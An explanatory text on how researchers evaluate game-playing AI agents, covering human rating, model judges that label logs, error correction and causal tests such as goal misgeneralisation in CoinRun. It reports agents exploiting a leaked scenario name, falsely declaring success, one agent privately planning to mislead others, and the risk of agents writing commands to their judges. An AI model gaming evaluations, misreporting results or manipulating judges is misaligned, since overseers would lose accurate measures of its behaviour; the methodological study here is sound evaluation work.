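Graded scales are more useful when judges have a description of each level. *Game-Creation-Agents* (2026), which evaluates AI systems that make games, had ten people grade both games in each of 20 pairs on five such scales, including core mechanics and depth of content, and then choose the game they preferred. The researchers kept the preferences separate from the grades, so readers can see whether people preferred the game they had graded higher.

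In much of the human rating published in 2026, people judge games and simulated worlds that AI has built, not how an agent plays. The methods for getting reliable answers also apply to judging an agent's play.

### Telling agents from people

BASALT judges also had to say which player seemed more human-like, and the 2021 competition gave a separate prize for human-likeness. Two studies of a much simpler activity, walking to a target in a 3D video game, indicate how well people can make this judgement.

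In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) showed 60 people pairs of videos and asked which video was more likely to show a human player. Half the participants compared human players with a "hybrid" agent, which received a coarse depth image along with numbers describing its position and goal. They picked the human 84 percent of the time. The other half compared human players with a "symbolic" agent, which received only the numbers. They picked the human 77 percent of the time.

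Both groups also compared the two agents directly, and most people thought the hybrid agent was more human-like. Yet people had told the hybrid agent apart from real players slightly more often than the other agent (84 versus 77 percent). These results are hard to reconcile if human-likeness is a single scale, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the two percentages came from different people.

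In the direct comparison, people chose the hybrid agent an average of 78 percent of the time in the first group and 62 percent in the second, although the researchers had matched the characteristics of the videos. Devlin and colleagues suggest that the videos people had seen earlier may have influenced their later judgements. If so, a rating of human-likeness partly depends on which other players are in the study.

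In a follow-up, *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) tried to build an agent that people couldn't identify as an AI. They noticed that the existing agents swung the camera wildly, bumped into walls and sometimes moved unusually slowly. They trained a new version with penalties for all three habits and gave it finer control over turning. After training, all the agents took about 12 seconds to reach the target, so the usual performance measure would have shown almost no difference between them.

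| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | Median uncertainty (1 = extremely certain, 5 = extremely uncertain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 83% | 2.17 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 83% | 1.92 |
| New agent | 92 | 50% | 2.17 |

The judges' median accuracy was 50 percent, the same as guessing, so the new agent passed the test. But each judge saw only six pairs, so a judge's accuracy could change only in steps of about 17 percentage points. Even with a median of 50 percent, judges might have been slightly able to spot the agent.

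The judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were equally certain about the symbolic agent, which they usually identified, and the new agent, which they didn't. Experience with games made no measurable difference. Milani and colleagues suspect this is because everyone knows what walking looks like, and they expect experience to matter more when people judge a full game.

The judges' written reasons help explain their mistakes. Accurate and inaccurate judges mentioned smooth movement about equally often, but the accurate ones more often took it as a sign of a person. The inaccurate ones more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly.

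Some judges had also understood the question differently. It asked which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world". One judge objected that a real person would be badly hurt by a jump in the video, while another thought that bumping into a wall was typical of a distracted player. The researchers checked 53 answers and found that 11 were clearly about how people play games and 2 about how people walk. They couldn't tell for the other 40. They recommend asking both questions, so that judges notice the difference.

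### Getting reliable judgements

Judges disagree most on questions that depend heavily on taste. *RTSGameBench* (2026) had four experienced players compare AI-generated scenarios for a strategy game, and they agreed least on which was more fun and better balanced. Narrower questions and example videos with explanations can bring judges' standards closer together. Having several people judge the same video also helps. If each of five judges is right 85 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 97 percent of the time. Extra judges help much less if they all make the same mistake, for example because the camera never shows the back of a house.

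A large number of judgements can also come from a small number of people. About ten of the 65 BASALT workers gave more than 100 answers each, and together they supplied at least a third of the data, though no single worker supplied more than about 10 percent. A simple way to check whether the ranking depends on any one of the busiest judges is to recalculate it with each of them left out in turn.

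Careless answers are a bigger problem when the judges are strangers paid by the task. BASALT accepted only workers who had completed at least 10,000 tasks on the site, with an approval rate of at least 99 percent. The organisers still threw out 417 answers, about 12 percent. They found many of these by reading the reasons workers gave, some of which were irrelevant or copied from earlier answers. This worked well in 2022, but a worker can now have a language model write a plausible reason in seconds. Newer studies also control what judges do before they answer. *Video2World* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rebuild scenes from real videos, accepted a preference only after at least 90 percent of each video had played. The six experts hired for *GAMEGO* (2026) had to play each AI-made game to the end.

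BASALT workers also had to score at least 65 percent on a short Minecraft quiz, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player. This is enough to exclude people who have never seen the game, but someone who passes may still not recognise a clever way to build. Experts are better at judging strategy, but they are harder to find, and a panel of four or six may share the same preferences. Since experience made no difference in the walking study, it is worth testing whether experts and novices disagree on a given task before paying for experts.

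Judges can also mistake a good appearance for success. In *RIFT* (2026), people compared interactive 3D scenes that AI agents had reconstructed from photographs. On one question, two raters gave the same answer for 69.3 percent of pairs. On another, which depended on physical details such as tiny gaps and whether a robot could grip an object, they agreed on only 48.0 percent, and Cohen's kappa was consistent with chance agreement. *RIFT* presents this as a reason to use its automatic physical tests. The disagreement shows that people couldn't judge these details reliably by eye, but separate evidence is needed to show that the automatic tests can.

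The remedy is to judge what happened separately from how good it looked. A program can check whether the animals are inside the pen, and people can judge whether the pen suits the village. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), which tests whether several players' views show the same AI-generated world, asks only one question per comparison, so the same two videos can get different verdicts on different qualities. It also hides which system made each video and randomises the videos' positions on the screen.

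The form should also distinguish a tie from a comparison that nobody can make. BASALT judges were told to answer "draw" on the best waterfall location if neither player had made a waterfall, which grouped two failures with two equally good choices. *MultiWorldBench* has a separate answer for invalid comparisons, and *Video2World* lets raters answer that they can't judge. All three raters chose that option in two comparisons where neither system had produced a working scene.

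In their 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues accepted that people might give too much weight to unimportant features. They argued that this wasn't a major problem in a competition, where the aim was to satisfy the judges, but that anyone using such judgements in the real world would need to check that they matched what mattered.

Finally, human judgements are expensive. The BASALT organisers spent $14,849 on them in 2022, which is about $4.87 per usable comparison, or $870 for each of the 17 players. They had planned to pay $15 an hour, but workers finished in about five minutes instead of the expected 15, so they actually paid nearly $44 an hour.

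Close contests cost the most to judge. If an agent wins 60 percent of its decisive comparisons, a researcher needs a margin of error below 10 percentage points to show that it is better than its opponent, which takes roughly 100 decisive comparisons. If draws are as common as they were in the animal pen task, the researcher needs judgments on about 170 pairs of videos, which cost more than $800 for two agents on one task.

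The BASALT videos and judgements are public, so a team can compare a new agent with the existing 17 players without paying people to rank those players again. For some tasks, an image classifier can also replace most of the human judgement. In *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) trained one to recognise caves, but still checked odd cases by eye, such as an agent that dug its own cave.

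## Using language models to read game logs

BASALT's judges needed about five minutes to compare two Minecraft videos, but reading the log of a long run takes far longer. A single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce, which makes software for studying AI agents. A transcript of 300,000 tokens is roughly 225,000 words, which would take 15 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Researchers usually have more than one to read. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025) describes evaluations that produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long.

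Researchers therefore often have another language model, called a model judge, read the logs. CivBench used one to produce its labels for executed plans. The researcher's software gives the judge instructions, the behaviour codes and part of the log, sometimes with screenshots or facts from the simulator. The judge has no other information about the episode. For each event it finds, it typically returns a label, the step numbers, a quotation, a confidence score and a short reason.

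### From a log to a table of labels

If the log is too long for the judge, the software has to split it. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language models in a simulated world, cuts the longest logs into overlapping segments, has the judge analyse each one and combines the results. The overlap helps because an event cut off at the end of one segment may appear whole in the next. The judge can still miss behaviour that spans distant segments, such as a plan that an agent writes on turn 40 and drops by turn 200.

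Splitting a log into segments also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly reports sabotage in 1 percent of the segments that contain none, and its mistakes are independent. In a run of 20 segments without sabotage, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent.

The judge in Gao and colleagues' software first picks out passages that indicate a behaviour, then labels each with a code from their vocabulary of agent actions. For unclear passages, it can consult difficult examples that people have already labelled, along with rules for deciding such cases.

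Each label should come with the exact passage it relies on. A program can then confirm that the passage occurs at that step of the log, which catches invented evidence. The program can't check whether the passage supports the label, so many researchers also have a model audit the labels against the log. Finally, a person labels a sample without seeing the judge's labels, and the researcher compares the two sets.

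Comparing a model's labels with a person's can reveal serious problems. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-120B and one person labelled the same 56 steps from eight trajectories. They found a similar number of behaviours per step (2.50 for the model and 2.34 for the person), but often different ones. The numbers of steps that both marked can be calculated from the published counts and kappas.

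| Behaviour | Steps marked by the person | Steps marked by the model | Steps marked by both | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 11 | 5 | 4 | 0.43 |
| Planning | 11 | 22 | 7 | 0.22 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 18 | 4 | 0.14 |

The model labeled twice as much planning as the person did, and less than half as much retrieval. The sample is small and the person may have made mistakes too, but the model's labels are too unreliable to support a claim about how much the agents planned.

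Gao and colleagues found much better agreement between a model and a person, with a kappa of 0.74 for broad actions. But their data was tidy sentences from research papers, which probably explains part of the difference, so the figure is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy on game logs.

### Minecraft Universe: grading videos

*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes Minecraft Universe, a collection of 3,452 basic Minecraft tasks with an automatic evaluator. The current version uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For each task, GPT-4o first writes criteria for six qualities, such as progress, efficiency and creativity. It then receives every 30th frame from a video of the attempt, looks for evidence on each quality and gives one of five grades, from 0 for "very poor" to 1 for "excellent".

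The researchers report 91.5 percent alignment between the evaluator and human ratings. To measure this, they collected 500 recordings of agents and people playing 60 tasks, and 20 expert players compared pairs of recordings of the same task. The experts could choose either recording, call a tie or say both were bad. The researchers kept only the pairs with a clear winner, which left 236. They counted the evaluator as preferring whichever recording it had graded higher.

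The 91.5 is an average F1 score over the six qualities. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. The score means that when people clearly preferred one recording, the evaluator usually did too. It doesn't mean that the evaluator correctly judges whether an agent completed its task 91.5 percent of the time. Both agents in a pair might have failed, and the test left out ties and double failures, which people found hardest to separate or least worth separating.

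The researchers also had people grade single recordings and compared those grades with the evaluator's.

| Quality | Choosing the better recording (F1) | Grading one recording (correlation with people) |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 100 | 0.63 |
| Action control | 96 | 0.76 |
| Efficiency | 92 | 0.75 |
| Use of materials | 91 | 0.70 |
| Recognising errors | 86 | 0.68 |
| Task progress | 84 | 0.78 |

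Of the qualities judged, creativity had the best result when the evaluator chose between two recordings and the worst when it graded one, so a judge that is good at comparing recordings may be much less reliable at grading them individually. People also disagreed more about creativity than about task progress, with correlations between their grades of 0.69 and 0.83 respectively. On creativity, the evaluator agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

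Results also varied by type of task, with F1 scores of 100 for survival and exploration, 85 for building, 73 for mining and 62 for crafting, where guessing would score around 50. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low crafting score to small details that the evaluator has to notice. The written criteria raised the average over these five types from 75 to 84. On a set of 30 recordings, the evaluator cost about an eighth as much as human judges. It is therefore useful for comparing many agents on exploration tasks, but judging crafting would still require people.

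### TerraLingua: tagging a log, then auditing the tags

In *TerraLingua*, agents live on a grid where they gather food, exchange or steal energy, reproduce and leave notes for others to read. Each run starts with 20 agents and can last 3,000 steps. The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, and one run could produce thousands of notes.

A judge called the AI Anthropologist reads the logs after each run, so it can't influence the agents. For individual agents, it uses a list of tags to label single events, such as a conflict, and longer behaviours, such as foraging. Each tag needs a description, step numbers, an exact quotation and a confidence score from 0 to 10. The judge then audits every tag against the log and passes, revises or rejects it. Some tags have specific audit rules. For example, to count as misinformation, what an agent told others must contradict what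 it had observed.

The judge needs the agents' private text to apply such rules. One agent left a note warning that food was sparse in the south, which looks like helpful advice. But it had written in its private reasoning that it wanted to mislead the others and keep the path clear for itself.

The audit can remove false tags, but its instructions are to check existing tags instead of starting again, so it won't recover events that the judge missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both the judging and the audit, so it may repeat the same errors in the audit.

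The judge must support each tag for an individual agent with a quotation from a message or a note, so it has to leave out events that no agent wrote about. In one published example, an agent takes 20 energy from another and sends no message. The judge could tag this theft only if some agent mentioned it. The study reports that hostile behaviour was rare and attributes this to the cooperative training of language models. That may be right, but the tagging rule would also make silent hostility look rarer than it was.

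A program can count thefts directly from the recorded actions, as *TerraLingua* does. Agents took energy far more often in the version where they couldn't see each other's notes than in the others, and the judge also found the most aggression there. Together, the count and the judge's tags are better evidence for the difference between versions than the tags alone. The study mentions comparing the judge's analyses with human assessments but gives no figure for their agreement, so it's hard to know how far to trust tags that no program can check.

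### CausalGame: one rubric and three judges

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses model judges to assess what an agent has understood. The agent designs drones and sees damage reports only from the ones that return. In some scenarios, a working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so the best designs leave the antenna weak. Most of the drones that return in these scenarios have a broken antenna, which can make strengthening it seem sensible. The agent can test up to 200 drones in ten batches. It then submits a final design and explains its choice, and the simulator tests the design on 1,000 drones.

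The judges receive a description of the true mechanism, facts from the simulator, the agent's final reflection and a summary of its actions. They mark each of six criteria as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, which earns 100, 50 or 0 percent of the available points.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Identifies the true mechanism | 5 |
| Identifies misleading correlations | 4 |
| Explains how the mechanism works and how to test it | 2 |
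| Supports conclusions with experimental results | 2 |
| Admits specific errors or uncertainties | 2 |
| Links data to conclusions | 1 |

The instructions also tell the judges to treat the agent's logs as untrusted and ignore any commands in them. Otherwise, an agent could raise its score by writing that the session deserves full marks.

Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Next-80B judged the sessions. Chen and colleagues measured how closely the models agreed using an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when most of the variation in scores comes from real differences between sessions. The correlation was 0.61 to 0.64 for the first three criteria, which concern causal reasoning, and 0.85 to 0.89 for the last three. The researchers point out that 87 to 92 percent of sessions scored zero on causal reasoning, which lowers the correlation just as rare codes lower kappa.

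These figures describe the average of three judges. For a single judge, the reliability is

r₁ = r₃ / (3 − 2r₃)

where r₃ is the published figure. This gives only about 0.34 to 0.37 for causal reasoning and 0.65 to 0.73 for the other criteria. A researcher who used one judge to save money would get much noisier scores.

The correlations don't compare the judges with people, and all three judges could make the same mistake. In one published evaluation, the judge wrote that it had received no description of the true mechanism and couldn't assess the agent's causal reasoning. It gave zero on all three causal criteria, with a confidence of 0.6 or 0.7, because its instructions were to choose "not satisfied" when evidence is insufficient. If the other judges received the same incomplete material, they would probably have agreed. It's unclear how many sessions this affected, but those criteria are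 worth 11 of the 16 points. A separate answer for cases that nobody can judge, like the one in *Video2World*, would have distinguished missing material from poor reasoning.

Chen and colleagues made one check that doesn't depend on the judges, using a program to track the designs that agents tried in 504 sessions of the antenna scenarios. In 9.7 percent of these sessions, the agent found a suitably weak antenna setting and then submitted a strong one. In one such session, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70 percent survival with the weak antenna before changing back. This supports the claim that agents often failed to understand the mechanism, even when they had found a good design.

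### Tools for searching many logs

Docent, made by Transluce, can search and group large collections of runs, store human labels and suggest behaviours worth investigating, so researchers don't have to build all this software themselves. It also helps them turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure for a model judge.

Docent separates exact database queries from what Transluce calls reading steps, in which a language model evaluates transcripts or earlier results. A query is enough to count how often an agent checked its rivals' progress in Civilization. Finding out whether the agent understood what it saw requires a reading step, so the answer depends on the language model's judgement.

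The AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* presents Inspect Scout, the institute's open-source tool. Its "scanners" search each transcript for something specific, using either a language model or a fixed text pattern. According to the tool's documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, scanners can detect badly configured environments, refusals and signs that an agent knows it is in a test. The tool can split long transcripts and compare a scanner's answers with human labels. A scanner can also run as part of an evaluation, so its results appear in the same log as the ordinary score.

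Meridian Labs advises trying a scanner on part of the data before validating it formally. Its example scanner checks whether a model appeared to solve a task in a way that went against the user's intent, though Meridian Labs warns in the documentation that this isn't a good prompt. In a game, the judge would have to guess what the designers wanted. A better question for CoastRunners would be whether the boat circled the same group of targets more than twice without completing a lap.

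These descriptions come from the organisations behind the tools, and independent tests of either tool's accuracy are hard to find. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provides some outside evidence that the general approach is useful. CAISI reports that it built AI tools for reading transcripts and used them to find and fix cases of cheating in its evaluations. This shows that such tools can find real problems, but not how many they miss. Even a good accuracy figure wouldn't necessarily carry over to another game, behaviour or judge, so each team has to measure accuracy for its own setup.

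### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes on a yes-or-no code. Sensitivity is the share of episodes with the behaviour that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of episodes without the behaviour that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true rate is p, the judge's flagged rate q is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

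Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8 percent of episodes for sabotage. The true rate is then (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5 percent. In 1,000 episodes, the judge would flag 80, but only about 32 of them would contain sabotage. Most flags would be false, even though the judge is right about 95 percent of the time, because episodes without sabotage are much more common.

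The same errors make agents look more alike than they are. If a second agent sabotaged twice as often as the first, in about 7 percent of episodes, the judge would flag 11 percent of its episodes, compared with 8 percent for the first.

When a behaviour is rare, the correction depends heavily on specificity. Suppose the figure of 0.95 came from a judge wrongly flagging ten of 200 episodes that a person had confirmed were free of sabotage. The 95 percent interval for specificity runs from about 0.91 to 0.97. The corrected rate would be zero at the low end, where false alarms alone would account for all the flags, and about 6 percent at the high end. Publishing only the 3.5 percent estimate hides most of this uncertainty.

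The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled sample as in the rest of the data. It becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the judge is then hardly better than guessing. In the planning example from *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, the model found 7 of the 11 steps that the person marked as planning (a sensitivity of 0.64) and correctly left 30 of the other 45 unmarked (a specificity of 0.67). Small errors in either estimate would therefore change the corrected rate a lot.

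### Favouring its own model family

A judge may rate text more favorably when it resembles its own. The judge's specificity or sensitivity in the formula would then differ between agents. Suppose two agents both sabotage in 3.5 percent of episodes, but the judge's specificity is 0.95 for one and 0.92 for the other. It would flag 8 percent of the first agent's episodes and 11 percent of the second's, so the second would wrongly look worse. Hiding the agents' names doesn't rule out this bias, since their writing style is still visible.

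*TerraLingua* mostly avoids the risk of judges favouring their own or related models, because it used Claude models to judge agents that ran on a DeepSeek model. *CausalGame* is more exposed because Grok 4.1 Fast was both a judge and one of the 30 models tested, and the other two judges were also related to models in the test. Using three judges from different companies limits the effect of any one judge's bias, but we can't tell from the published agreement figures whether Grok favoured itself.

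The researchers could test for this with scores they already have. If the Grok judge rated the Grok agent 2 points above the other agents on average, while the other judges rated it only 1 point above, the extra point would suggest favouritism. Human labels for some of the same sessions would help rule out the possibility that the Grok judge was just more accurate about that agent.

### Accepting the agent's account

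Agents describe what they are doing as they play, and a judge that reads only those descriptions may treat them as facts. In *CausalGame*, agents declared success in 39 sessions where the design had clearly failed. *CausalGame* also gave its judges the real survival rate, which should make them less likely to accept such claims.

*TerraLingua* has weaker protection in one part of its analysis, where the judge sorted the agents' notes into four types. One type was "institutional structures", meaning shared systems that the group uses repeatedly. But the published prompt gives the judge only the note's name and text, so a note titled "collaboration wiki" could count as an institution even if no other agent ever read it. The logs record who read each note, and the researchers used them to show that notes reached about 41 percent of agents within a community and 6 percent outside it. Giving the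 judge those figures for each note would have let it check whether a supposed institution had any users.

Another note described an "Energy Sharing Hub" that agents could "activate" to transfer energy. Notes in this world are only text and can't transfer anything. The judge still gave the note 4 out of 5 for novelty. That may be fair for a new idea, but a reader could easily take the score to mean that the agents had invented a working device.

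### Missing what is only on the screen

A model that judges videos can miss events because it doesn't see every frame. At 20 frames a second, taking one frame in 30 leaves 1.5 seconds between images, which is long enough for an agent to open the wrong menu and close it. These gaps may have contributed to the Minecraft evaluator's low score on crafting. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this, but they could by giving the evaluator every fifth frame of the same recordings.

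Judges that read only text can miss more mistakes, because they don't see objects that the agent never mentioned. Claude Opus 4.5 overlooked a key card in Pokémon Red. If it never mentioned the card, its written log would contain no sign of it. A judge would need the screenshots, or a list of nearby objects from the game's memory, to notice the mistake.

### Finding only what the codes describe

None of *CausalGame*'s six criteria covers looking up the answer. During early runs, the researchers noticed that some agents' reports were suspiciously well informed, and traced this to the game's interface, which exposed each scenario's hidden name. One agent read "env_shift" in a name and concluded that conditions would change between the two stages, without collecting any data that showed this.

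The 13 affected models repeated the hidden name in 20 to 62 percent of their final reports. In those sessions, access to the name raised survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The researchers removed the leak before collecting their main results. A judge using only the rubric might have rewarded these agents for identifying the mechanism, since their explanations could well have been correct.

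Some designs let the judge record behaviour that the designers did not anticipate. The software from Gao and colleagues can propose a new code when none fits. *TerraLingua* has an "unexpected" tag, but only for broad patterns in an agent's life, so the judge must still give a strange single event one of the listed tags. Both approaches depend on the judge recognising that something is odd. A person who knows the game may be better at this, particularly when an agent does well for the wrong reason.

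### What people still have to check

People have to write the codes and label a sample that includes every agent and type of game in the comparison. If they check only the episodes that the judge flagged, they can't find what it missed.

In the sabotage example, a person could watch all 80 flagged episodes and a random 200 of the 920 unflagged ones. If 32 of the flagged episodes and one of the 200 others contained sabotage, the estimated total would be 32 + 920 / 200 ≈ 37, or 3.7 percent of all 1,000 episodes. This estimate doesn't require separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. But one case in 200 is compatible with a rate of nearly 3 percent among the unflagged episodes, which would put the total at almost 6 percent. Counting missed cases takes a lot of work because a person has to watch many ordinary episodes to find them.

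Probe tasks can reduce the work of checking the judge. Researchers could mix recordings of scripted players like those in *Fig* into the logs and see how many the judge finds. This would probably overestimate how well the judge detects sabotage in practice, because scripted sabotage is likely to be more obvious than sabotage an agent comes up with itself.

Someone also has to read a few complete logs without any codes in mind, and look at the screen wherever the text leaves out what happened. If the judge model, its instructions or the harness changes, the team has to rerun the judge on the human-labelled sample, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

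## Checking whether an explanation of behaviour is true

A well-tested judge might find that an agent abandoned its plans in 30 percent of episodes. The agent may have lost its notes or found something better to do, and more labels of the same kind won't show which. To find out, researchers have to turn each explanation into a prediction, then change something in the game, the harness or the agent and see whether the prediction holds.

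### What each kind of claim needs

Descriptions of agents often combine three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Example from Breakout | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did X | In this game, the ball went through a gap in the bricks and bounced around behind them | A replay or log of that game |
| It tends to do X | The agent opens a gap in most games | A count over many independent games, with a margin of error |
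| It does X because of Y | The agent sends the ball to the gap because it has learned to recognise gaps | An experiment that changes Y, keeps everything else the same and checks whether X changes |

"The agent aims at the gap" sounds like a description of a video, but "aims" includes a claim about what causes the behaviour. Watching more games can't confirm that claim. If an agent sends the ball through a gap on the left in 990 of 1,000 games, it might recognise gaps, or it might just have a habit of hitting the ball to the left, which creates the gaps there.

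### The Breakout tunnel

People commonly explained the tunnel, a gap in the Breakout bricks, by saying the agent had learned to aim there. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested that explanation and saliency maps, a popular kind of evidence for it.

A saliency map is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the screen with the most influence on a network's output. One common method blurs a small patch of the image, runs the network again and measures the change:

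saliency of a patch = size of (output for the original image − output for the image with that patch blurred)

The program does this for every patch and gives the brightest colours to those with the largest changes. Other methods cover whole objects or calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

A bright patch is evidence that the output depends on those pixels, but it is not evidence of what the network has recognised there. The game would never produce the blurred image, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to normal play.

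In one frame from Atrey and colleagues' own agent, the saliency map was bright around a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had noticed the tunnel and was aiming for it. If the agent recognises tunnels in general, a tunnel somewhere else should be about as bright. To test this, the researchers used an editable version of Breakout to slide the whole pattern of bricks sideways, tunnel included. The tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right.

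The paddle was on the right, so the change might have been due to the tunnel's distance from it. To check this, the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and in another test they mirrored the whole arrangement. The original saliency pattern still didn't follow the tunnel. They concluded that the pattern depended heavily on where things were on the screen.

This is good evidence that the map doesn't show the agent had a general concept of a tunnel. It is weaker evidence about aiming, because the experiment measured saliency, not where the ball went. Atrey and colleagues also trained their agent with a different algorithm from the one DeepMind used for the agent in its famous video, so the two agents may have learned different things.

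A more direct test would be to start the agent from copies of the same saved game, with the tunnel on the left, on the right or filled in, and record where the ball next hits the wall. The hits should move with the tunnel if the agent aims at tunnels, but stay where they were if it has a habit of hitting to one side.

### Two mistakes in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues ran two more tests in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent might be using the score to track its position along a familiar route. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers.

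These changes to the displayed score lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, often because the agent died early, so its play did depend on the score. But the score's saliency stayed much the same throughout, so the saliency map couldn't show which changes hurt the agent badly.

The researchers had also noticed that enemies seemed brighter in the saliency maps when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. They measured this over 1,000 frames and found that the relationship was weak, and for some of the five enemies it was reversed. This simple measurement cast doubt on the explanation before anyone ran an experiment. When the researchers then moved enemies closer or farther away, saliency hardly changed.

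### A survey and a template

To see how often researchers test such explanations, Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 papers, that relied on saliency maps. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. For one, this was more saliency maps from further runs, and for the other two, researchers changed what was on the screen. The survey is from 2019, so it doesn't show what researchers do now.

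Some of the claims could not be tested as written. One was that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. No observation could disprove this, because nobody had specified what would count as misunderstanding.

Atrey and colleagues suggest writing each claim in a fixed form:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behaviour B}

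One explanation of an agent's play in Breakout is that it attends to the bricks, identifies a partly finished tunnel, and moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. Researchers can check each part separately. A saliency map is evidence that the agent attends to the bricks, moving the tunnel tests whether the agent can identify it, and tracking the ball tests whether the agent hits it towards the tunnel.

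Putting the claim about the diver in this form also makes it testable, and a test could find it false. If the agent treats divers as enemies, it should shoot at a diver about as often as at an enemy in the same place, and more often than at empty water.

Editing the game to test an explanation can alter more than the researcher intended. Atrey and colleagues borrow the term "fat-hand" for such interventions. For example, sliding the bricks also changed the tunnel's distance from the paddle. Agents with memory are harder to test because they may remember how the game looked before the edit.

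### A coin in the wrong place

The Breakout experiment left the agent's aim uncertain, but an experiment in a simpler game, CoinRun, gave a clearer answer. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels, but always placed the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

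The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. But going to the coin and always moving right earned the same reward in every training level, so training scores could not show which goal the agents had learned, however many levels they played.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. They had kept their skills but were pursuing a goal their designers had not intended, which the researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

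Even in the new levels, the success rate alone could make an agent look as if it wanted the coin but was only moderately good at reaching it. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, because a player who runs right often bumps into the coin on the way. The standard agent's small advantage may have come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues dealt with the same problem by measuring how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

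"Keep going right" fitted the agent's behaviour, but the coin had always been beside a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall instead. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. An agent that had learned to go to the wall should have stopped there or come back. The agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so the 95 percent upper bound on its rate of stopping is about 2.6 percent.

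The agent's network also contained a critic, a part that estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall, and they did not discernibly change when a coin was present. The agent's actions therefore suggested a different goal from the critic's estimates. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring an agent's goals from its predicted reward, though less so in XLand, where the predictions guided the agents' actions.

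The researchers also tested whether the lack of variety in training caused the problem. When just 2 percent of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

Each of these experiments can distinguish only between explanations that somebody thought of. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. "It goes to the yellow line" correctly described the training runs, but nobody could have told from them whether the colour or the shape mattered.

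### Gemini's "panic"

Causal claims about language models are often less precise than "keep going right". *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes what it calls "agent panic" in the Pokémon Blue runs. When the Pokémon in Gemini 2.5 Pro's party were low on health, or on the power points they need to use their moves, the model repeatedly reasoned about the need to heal them or escape from the dungeon. Its reasoning also seemed to get worse. For example, it stopped using its pathfinder, a second copy of Gemini that planned routes. This happened often enough for viewers of the stream to recognise it.

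The researchers were fairly careful, writing that the model "simulates" panic and that the state "appears to correlate" with worse reasoning. But they gave no counts and didn't compare these stretches of play with calmer ones, so even the correlation is based on an impression. A first step would be to use the logs to compare how often the model called the pathfinder on low-health turns and on other turns in the same dungeons.

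If the correlation held up, it would still have several possible explanations:

- Health tends to run low deep inside long, confusing dungeons, where the model might play badly anyway.
- The model may stop using the pathfinder first, then wander, meet more wild Pokémon and lose health as a result.
- It may have made a sensible change of plan. The move Dig and the item Escape Rope take the player straight out of a dungeon, so a model that intends to use one doesn't need a route.
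- The repeated warnings may be the problem. The harness replaced the record of recent actions with a summary every 100 turns, and summaries full of warnings could keep the model's attention away from its tools.

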